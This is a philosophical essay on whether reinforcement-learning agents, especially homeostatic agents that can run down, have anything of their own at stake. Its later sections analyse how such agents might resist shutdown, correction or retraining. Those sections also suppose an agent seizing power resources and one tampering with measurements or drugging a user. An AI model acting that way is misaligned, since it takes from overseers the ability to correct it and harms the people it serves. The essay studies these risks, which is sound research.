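Rafiee and Sutton regard the step to reinforcement learning as significant because it makes evaluation part of the agent's activity. If a Spanish tutor's value function predicts a higher exam mark after a good week, the tutor has judged that week's teaching without anyone rating it. The criteria, however, "remain externally defined through the reward function", so the tutor can work out which lessons lead to higher marks but not that higher marks are better.

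The term "grounded" can be confusing because it describes only where a measurement comes from, not the standard of success. An exam result is a grounded reward, but the examiner only produces the number 72. A developer, or a network that a developer trained, turns this number into a reward and makes a higher one better. So the tutor, unlike a bacterium, doesn't get its standard of success from the environment.

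A thermostat measures the room's temperature, but a person sets its target. A better thermometer would make the reading more accurate without giving the thermostat a preference of its own about the temperature. Likewise, even a perfectly accurate tracker wouldn't make fitness good for the fitness assistant.

Researchers have tried to make the criteria less dependent on people. An agent with intrinsic motivation might receive a reward whenever it gets better at predicting its surroundings, so it can find things to learn that nobody listed. Other methods let an agent learn by treating whatever it achieved as if that had been the goal. Rafiee and Sutton count these as progress, but conclude that nobody has yet built an agent whose standards arise from its own organisation, as enactivists require. People still wrote the rule that rewards better prediction. Rafiee and Sutton also ask what self-maintenance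 would mean for a machine, and whether it would concern the battery, the hardware or the skills it has learned.

### Evolution set animals' rewards too

The squirrel likes nuts because natural selection favoured ancestors whose brains made food rewarding. Singh and colleagues did something similar when they searched thousands of reward functions for the ones that gave their simulated agents the highest fitness. If a reward is external because a developer chose it, an animal's reward seems external too, since the animal didn't choose it. The test of who sets the standard would then rule out every animal as well as every machine.

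Enactivists can answer by distinguishing how a standard arose from what maintains it now. If a chemist assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule, identical to a natural one, it would have no ancestors, so natural selection could not have set its standard. It would still starve without food. Evolution explains why bacteria have sugar sensors, but sugar is good for this cell because of the cell's present condition. Weber and Varela similarly hold that genes affect an organism only as its body interprets them according to its current needs.

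This answer works well for hunger and less well for reproduction. Pacific salmon stop feeding, swim upriver, spawn and die. If outcomes are good for an animal only when they help it survive, spawning should be bad for a salmon, yet its whole body is adapted for it. Like the paperclip agent, the salmon puts something else ahead of its own survival.

Weber and Varela think an organism maintains an identity and a way of living. They do not think mere survival is the point of life, and they quote Jonas's question, "duration of what?" They also say that a multicellular animal gets its autonomy partly through its nervous system, not only through the chemistry of each cell. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) describe later enactive ideas of autonomy as extensions of the theory of autopoiesis, and perhaps departures from it.

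These extensions accommodate the salmon, but they weaken the contrast with machines. If a pattern of nervous activity can have a stake in its own continuation, having a stake no longer depends on metabolism alone. An enactivist then has to explain why a pattern of activity in an artificial network could not have one too. That explanation would have to be based on whether the pattern sustains itself, not just on the difference between living tissue and silicon.

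### Agency without life

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that machines can be agents without being alive. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he defends calling reinforcement learning systems agents, but denies that supervised learning produces agents. Both kinds of system learn to produce particular outputs for particular inputs, but only reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output is useful for, because the output affects what the system encounters next. The label a program gives one photograph doesn't change which photograph it sees next, whereas a tutoring program that sets harder exercises changes what its student can do the following week, and can learn to use that effect.

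Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He adds that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something that may reasonably count as acting for reasons. A health assistant that recommends an evening walk because it predicts better sleep would be an example. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) defines agents, both natural and artificial, entirely by this ability to model what would happen if they acted in different ways.

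On that definition, the health assistant is a better candidate for agency than the bacterium, which probably has no model of alternatives and only compares the current sugar concentration with the concentration a moment ago. The enactive account ranks the bacterium higher. Both can be right about something, because the definition concerns how a system chooses, while the enactive account concerns what the choices mean for the system. A solicitor, for example, can choose very well on behalf of a client even if the client's inheritance makes no difference to the solicitor.

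Butlin seems to have described a real kind of agency, but one that does not by itself give a system anything at stake. An enactivist might reply that a system with nothing at stake only behaves as if it had goals. That seems too strong, because the health assistant's prediction about sleep explains why it recommends the walk, and the assistant would recommend something else if the prediction changed. Most of Silver and Sutton's proposal needs only this kind of agency; an assistant can, for example, teach Spanish well without suffering when its student fails an exam.

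### Does it depend on who is looking?

A more radical reply questions whether there is any fact about what a system's goals are. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) start from a definition of agency that Di Paolo helped to write. In their version, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make some other choice before applying each condition, and they call these choices a reference frame. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and two of them, Singh and Precup, wrote the "reward is enough" paper with Silver and Sutton.

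The goal is the condition that matters most here, but it is easy to attribute goals to simple objects. A thermostat stuck at 20 degrees behaves as if its goal were to keep the dial there, and a rock behaves as if it wanted to roll downhill. Defining goals mathematically, as rewards, does not solve this problem. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, every course of action does equally well, so any behaviour is consistent with that reward. To rule out such empty goals, an observer needs a further principle, such as preferring the goals that best help predict what the system will do.

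The other conditions raise similar difficulties. When a person taps the ground with a stick, an observer could draw the person's boundary at the hand or at the tip of the stick. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes the observer includes. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts as adapting, but not if the program itself has to change. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work.

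Some of the founders of autopoiesis would have sympathised. Maturana thought that purposes belong to an observer's description of a living system, and *Living systems* contrasts his approach with that of the enactivists, who think purpose belongs in the explanation of life. Weber and Varela also ask whether a self-organising system really has its apparent goals or whether an observer adds them to neutral behaviour, and they think the system really has them.

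Their best reason is that a cell makes its own boundary. An observer may count the bacterium and half the surrounding drop of water as one system, but only the part inside the membrane will fall apart when the food runs out. A thermostat does not break down because the room is cold, wherever an observer draws the line around it. This difference between the bacterium and the thermostat would exist even if nobody described them.

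This still leaves us to choose which system we are talking about. Some bacteria infected by a virus kill themselves before the virus can spread to their neighbours, which is bad for the cell but good for the colony. Anyone making a claim about stakes therefore has to specify the system, and sometimes more than one choice is reasonable. For the fitness assistant, the system could be the program, the company that runs it, or the program and its user together. The last does have something at stake, but only because it includes the user.

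### Stakes without feelings, and feelings without stakes

None of the three tests depends on whether a system feels anything. A patient under general anaesthetic has a great deal at stake in her oxygen supply, although she would feel nothing if it failed. A bacterium could have something at stake all its life and never feel anything. Weber and Varela write as though stakes and experience go together, and attribute a subjective perspective to even the simplest organisms. Their argument supports this only if "perspective" means that things can be good or bad for the organism, because it doesn't show that a hungry cell feels anything.

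The opposite combination may also be possible. In slides for a 2026 talk, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, Butlin considers what it would take for an AI system to have experiences that feel good or bad, and treats consciousness as a separate requirement. He discusses the claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests such experiences require. His counterargument has three steps:

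1. Animals have good and bad experiences connected with events outside their own bodies, such as those involved in reproduction.
2. A system that is not alive could copy the internal processes behind these experiences.
3. Conscious experiences depend on what happens inside a system.

If all three are true, a machine could have pleasant or painful experiences without having anything at stake in the enactive sense. An enactivist would probably reject the second step and say that the processes behind an animal's pleasure can't be separated from the living body they regulate. Nobody has an experiment that would settle the disagreement.

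Butlin also gives a reason to doubt that a machine would feel reward itself. In a simple form of training, a network processes an input and produces an action, and the training program then adjusts the network's weights according to the reward. The reward arrives too late to affect how the network processed that input, and the network never receives the reward as input. The health assistant might then not even register the number meant to measure how well it is doing. Other designs give the network its past rewards as input, so his argument does not cover every system.

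Butlin finds a more promising candidate in AlphaGo, whose value network rates possible future positions and so influences which move the program makes. It does this during matches, after training has finished and without receiving any reward. Butlin does not claim that AlphaGo was conscious, but he argues that a state which evaluates something and guides further processing could meet the other conditions for a good or bad experience, whether or not the system is still learning from reward.

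## Agents with needs that can go unmet

Silver and Sutton list hunger as a possible grounded signal. In a meal-planning assistant, the hunger would be the user's, but some researchers train agents that can run short of something themselves. Their method, homeostatic reinforcement learning, is named after homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature and blood sugar within survivable limits. The agent's reward depends on changes in its own internal state, such as its energy reserve.

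### Reward as the relief of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed the method as a theory of how animals learn. They describe an animal's internal state as a list of variables, each with a set point, which is its ideal level. Drive is a number that grows as the state moves away from the set points. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces drive:

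reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, and drive is the square of the distance from 10. The table shows the reward for a meal that adds 2 units of energy.

| Energy before the meal | Drive before | Energy after the meal | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 36 | 28 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 9 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 4 | −4 |

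The same food earns a starving agent 28 points and a nearly full one nothing, because the meal takes the nearly full agent as far above the set point as it had been below. The agent therefore has a reason to stop eating, which it would not have if it were rewarded for every meal.

Drive can also combine several needs, for example as the straight-line distance between the agent's current state and its set points. Suppose an agent is 3 units short of food. If it has enough water, a meal that makes up the shortage reduces drive from 3 to 0, for a reward of 3. If it is also 4 units short of water, drive starts at 5 (the square root of 3² + 4²) and the same meal reduces it only to 4, for a reward of 1. Keramati and Gutkin use this effect to explain why one need can suppress another in animals, as when hunger inhibits sexual behaviour.

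They also show that such an agent has to discount later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. An agent that goes from 6 to 10 then earns 16 points, whether it eats at once or goes hungry for a month first. With a discount factor γ below 1 and a stream that never ends, the total is:

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

D₀ is the current drive, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping later drives low, especially the nearest ones.

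Under this formula, an agent at its set point has a D₀ of zero, so the most reward it can expect from continuing is also zero. If somebody deleted it then, and the deletion only stopped the reward, it would lose no reward, whereas a hungry agent would lose the reward from its next meal. Drive reduction therefore gives an agent a reason to eat, but not necessarily a reason to avoid dying. To give it one, its designers have to count death as a loss, for example by treating it as the largest possible distance from the set point.

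Even in animals, reward doesn't always match need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water by mouth, but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that animals estimate from taste and smell how much a food or drink will help, and that this estimate produces the reward. This would explain why animals seek out saccharin, which is sweet but has no calories. A reviewer for eLife, the journal that published the theory, objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. To account for overeating, the published theory gives very tasty food some extra reward that doesn't depend on need. This reproduced overeating in simulation, where agents with access to such food settled above their set point.

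### Experiments with agents that can run down

An agent that learns by trial and error might have to starve before it finds out that starving is bad. Keramati and Gutkin tested whether a simulated agent could avoid this. The agent started 30 units from its set point, without knowing which actions were good, and in each trial moved its internal state one unit up or down. A step in the wrong direction increased drive, so the agent became less likely to repeat it. In a million trials, the agent never went more than 40 units from the set point. Among 100,000 agents run for 1,500 trials each, the greatest distance any agent reached was 61 units.

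Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals could learn to avoid lethal extremes in this way without experiencing them. Whether they could depends on where the lethal limit lies. If a distance of 50 had been fatal, at least one of the 100,000 agents would have died while learning.

The agents in that experiment changed their internal state directly, but a living body runs down even when it does nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) added this decline to the theory. Its simulated agent had to keep acting to hold its internal state steady, and learned behaviour that helped it survive. In a follow-up, *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent searches a square area for the resources it needs, without knowing at first how its body or surroundings will respond. Yoshida, Sprekeler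 and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies as a side effect of regulating themselves, because they had to reach food.

Real robots also have internal conditions to regulate. Engineers recently trained a four-legged robot to account for the temperature of its motors. One neural network had already learned to walk over varied ground, and a second learned to adjust the robot's movements as the motors warmed up. Carrying 3 kg, the robot walked for more than 13 minutes with both networks, but its motors overheated in about five with the first network alone. Heat can damage these motors whatever number the program records, so the robot has a physical limit that the simulated agents lack. But the engineers wanted the motors kept cool so that the robot would walk well, and they could let it cool down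 and start again.

### Robots that could come to harm

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio observed that researchers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and asked whose goals these are. They proposed going further by giving robots an overriding goal of their own, to keep their bodies in working order.

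Man and Damasio suggested making these robots from soft materials with sensors throughout. Broken glass could tear a soft hand but would not harm a steel gripper, and a robot that sensed the tear would have a reason to let go and be more careful next time. They hoped that such robots would develop an equivalent of feelings, which they regard as the way a body's condition shows up in the mind. Their paper proposed this new class of machine but did not report building one.

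The softness matters because damage can make further damage harder to avoid. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, define vulnerability as a loop in which an agent's condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. A robot with a torn hand may be unable to plug in its charger, and once its battery is flat, it can't get the hand repaired. The energy variable in the table above has no such loop, because the agent can eat as easily at level 2 as at level 9.

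Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a software version of the idea in *Need is All You Need* (2024). They trained neural networks to recognise pictures of digits or clothes, and made each network's classifications speed up or slow down its learning. A network that classified badly could therefore damage its ability to learn. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, the vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This is evidence that vulnerability can be useful to a learning system, but it doesn't establish that the network had anything to lose, since the researchers could restart it at any time.

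### The argued path to care

Damasio is also one of ten authors of Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, who argue that agents with vulnerable bodies could come to care about others. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. An agent with a body is part of its environment, so events can change its sensors, its limbs and the system that chooses its actions.
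2. Unless it acts, it drifts towards terminal states, in which nothing it does has any effect and from which no reset recovers it.
3. To stay out of these states for long, it has to keep many future options open and under its control. Christov-Moore and colleagues call this empowerment.
4. Other agents affect which options stay open, so an agent that depends on them has a reason to keep them able to act.
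5. The boundary between an agent and its surroundings depends partly on what it can predict and coordinate with. An agent may therefore come to treat reliable partners as part of itself, and look after them as it looks after its own body.

The first two steps describe how to set up an agent. The experiments above support a modest version of the third, since they show that simulated agents can learn to maintain themselves. The argument about care depends on the last two steps. The most relevant evidence that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite is an earlier version of Yoshida and Man's study, which supports these two steps less strongly than the argument requires.

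Yoshida and Man based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can either eat it or pass it to the other, the Partner, which can do nothing. At each step, an agent with high energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to low energy, where it stays until it gets food. The episode ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row. They compared four Possessors: one that could not observe the Partner's energy, one that could, one whose own drive included half of the Partner's drive, and one that both observed the Partner's energy and shared its drive in this way.

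Possessors without the shared drive did not learn to help, even when they could see that the Partner was starving. Possessors with the drive passed food often enough to sustain both agents. If they could also observe the Partner's energy, they passed food more selectively, when that energy was low.

In a second simulation, the Possessor had to carry food across a row of five squares. Yoshida and Man also ran a version in which it could not observe the Partner's energy directly and saw only the Partner's expression, a set of five numbers that depended on that energy. The Possessor could learn to read this expression from how its own energy affected its own expression. The table shows how many steps both agents survived on average.

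| Possessor | With training in reading expressions | Without training |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the Partner's expression | 356 | 368 |
| Shares the Partner's estimated drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625 | 1,125 |

Survival times varied widely between runs, but the shared drive clearly made a difference. This is good evidence that an agent will help others if its designers build the others' needs into its reward. It doesn't show that care develops out of self-maintenance, because the agents that maintained only themselves let their partners starve. In the earlier version, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), Yoshida and Man conclude that helping seems to require some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis.

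Christov-Moore and colleagues could reply that this was not a fair test of their fourth step. The Partner's starvation ended the episode for both agents, so an agent that valued its own survival should have shared its food for selfish reasons. But these agents were rewarded for reducing their drives, and if the end of an episode only stops the reward, a well-fed Possessor loses nothing when it ends. A better test would use agents for which the end counts as a loss and check whether they still helped a partner they no longer needed.

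Another study that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite comes closer to what they want. Its agents maximise the variety of their future actions and states rather than a reward for survival. In one simulation, such an agent gave up some of its own freedom to let a pet move around more, although its objective did not include helping. But the researchers had included the pet's states among those the agent represented, so here too they had drawn the boundary of the self around both the agent and the pet. Neither study shows an agent extending that boundary without such help, as the fifth step requires.

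### A need or a model of one

In all these simulations, energy is a number in a computer's memory. When it falls to zero, the computer runs as well as before and uses about as much electricity. A programmer could rename the variable "distance from home" and the agent would learn exactly the same behaviour, whereas renaming a bacterium's hunger would not turn it into something else. This suggests that the simple agents have only a model of a need, though biologists may find that model very useful.

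Designers can connect the variable more closely to the agent. Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest blurring a simulated agent's vision as its energy falls, weakening its limbs, erasing some of its memories or limiting how much it can compute at each step. A shortage would then make the agent less capable, a loop that Yoshida and Man call vulnerability. The strongest version would delete the agent's network, keeping no copies, when its energy reached zero. The agent would then need to act to stay in existence, which comes close to the enactive condition of precariousness. However, this would hold only while someone enforced the deletion rule, whereas a bacterium that runs out of energy dies without such a rule.

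Most experiments do the opposite. When an agent in Yoshida and Man's simulation starves, the program starts a new episode. The network keeps what it has learned, so it is a little better at keeping the next simulated body alive. In their third simulation, two agents move around a field and feed each other, and both train the same network. If one runs too low on energy to move, the network can't use that body until the other agent brings food. If one starves, the episode ends for both, and the network starts the next with two working bodies.

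A backup has a similar effect on a real robot. If a robot falls down a lift shaft and its owner loads the previous day's backup into a new body, it has lost a day of learning. If a hundred robots run copies of the same program, the fall destroys one of the program's hundred bodies. Whether the original robot survives in its copy depends on what we count as the robot, but it at least loses much less than an animal would in the same accident.

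Christov-Moore and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining terminal states from the agent's point of view. A state can count as terminal even if someone else could repair the agent, as long as the agent itself can do nothing to get out of it. This makes sense for predicting behaviour, since an agent that doesn't know about its backup may avoid the lift shaft as carefully as one that has none. But it is less convincing as an account of what the agent has at stake, because the possibility of outside repair can still matter to the agent, just as it matters a great deal to an unconscious patient whether a doctor can revive her.

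Rafiee and Sutton ask whether a machine would be maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned competence. How much a robot could lose also depends on the answer.

| What the robot maintains | How it can fail | What can undo the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | The battery runs flat | A charger |
| Hardware | A joint wears out or a soft hand tears | A repair or a new part |
| Learned competence | New learning overwrites an old skill, or the memory is destroyed | A backup |

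Battery charge looks most like hunger, but running out of it is the least serious of the three losses, because a robot with a flat battery can sit idle until somebody charges it. Hardware damage is more serious, especially in a soft body that wears out. Learned competence is the only one of the three that could be unique to a particular robot, so losing it could be permanent, but only if there were no backup, and backups are easy to make. To give a robot as much to lose as an animal has, its developers would probably have to keep no backups. They would then lose one of their best safety tools, the ability to restore an earlier version when the current one goes wrong.

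### The cost of having something to lose

Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. Byrnes expects the same of many kinds of agent, but an agent built to make paperclips would resist only to make more paperclips. An agent whose reward depends on its own continuation has a more direct reason to resist, and success at some other goal would not remove that reason.

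The strength of this reason depends on how the reward function treats death. An agent at its set point loses nothing if its reward stops. If its designers instead count death as an energy level of zero, so that the agent will avoid dying, death raises its drive from 0 to 100, a loss of 100 points. If being switched off counts as death, the agent would let its energy fall to 1, and lose 81 points, to prevent someone from switching it off.

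The designers could write an exception, so that the agent loses 100 points for starving but none for an authorised shutdown. This might work, though the agent would have to learn the distinction correctly, and a hungry agent would still want to eat before being shut down. The exception also weakens the claim that the agent has something of its own at stake, because designers who can decide that shutdown doesn't matter to the agent are still setting its standard of success. They couldn't make the exception if the agent's survival mattered to it regardless of how they wrote the reward.

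A homeostatic reward is safer in one respect, because the agent can have enough. At level 10 it gains nothing from another meal, while a paperclip agent always gains from another paperclip, so it has less reason to take over a power station. It might still want one to guard against future shortages, particularly if it plans years ahead, since there is no obvious point at which its supply becomes perfectly secure.

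What the agent maintains also determines which corrections it would resist. A robot that maintains its battery charge has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, and one that maintains its hardware has a reason to avoid being taken apart. If it maintains its learned competence, it has a reason to resist retraining. This would be the worst case for Silver and Sutton, because they propose to fix a bad reward function by changing the reward and letting the agent learn from the new one.

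Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that vulnerable agents will be easier to correct because they would share people's priorities. They also expect an agent that has suffered irreversible damage to be cautious about drastic actions. They think a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous than one that might resist shutdown. That comparison is reasonable, since an agent that depends on a stable climate and a working power grid has some reason to protect them. But they offer no experiment in which a vulnerable agent accepted correction, and there are several reasons to doubt that one would.

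An agent's caution may cover only what is irreversible for itself. A robot that learns to keep its motors cool doesn't learn from that how easily a person suffocates, and for an agent without a backup, the most irreversible event is its own permanent shutdown. People and robots may also share fewer needs than the argument assumes. In Yoshida and Man's simulations, both agents had the same kind of energy and expressed it in the same way, so each could learn about the other from its own state. A robot that runs on electricity can't learn what chest pain looks like this way.

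An agent that cares for people only because they are useful to it will also stop caring when they are no longer useful. An eldercare robot that needs its patient to plug it in has a reason to keep her healthy, but it loses this reason once it can plug itself in. Building her needs into the robot's drive would avoid that problem, but if the robot believes that she will be worse off without it, its concern for her becomes one more reason to resist being switched off.

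Yoshida and Man's results suggest a different design. The Possessor helped because its drive included the Partner's, so a developer could build an agent whose drive includes only another's needs and none of its own. Such an agent would have no direct reason to preserve itself. But it would be much like Silver and Sutton's fitness assistant, whose reward depends on somebody else's body. It would have nothing of its own at stake, and it could still get more reward by tampering with the measurements or drugging the person it was supposed to help.
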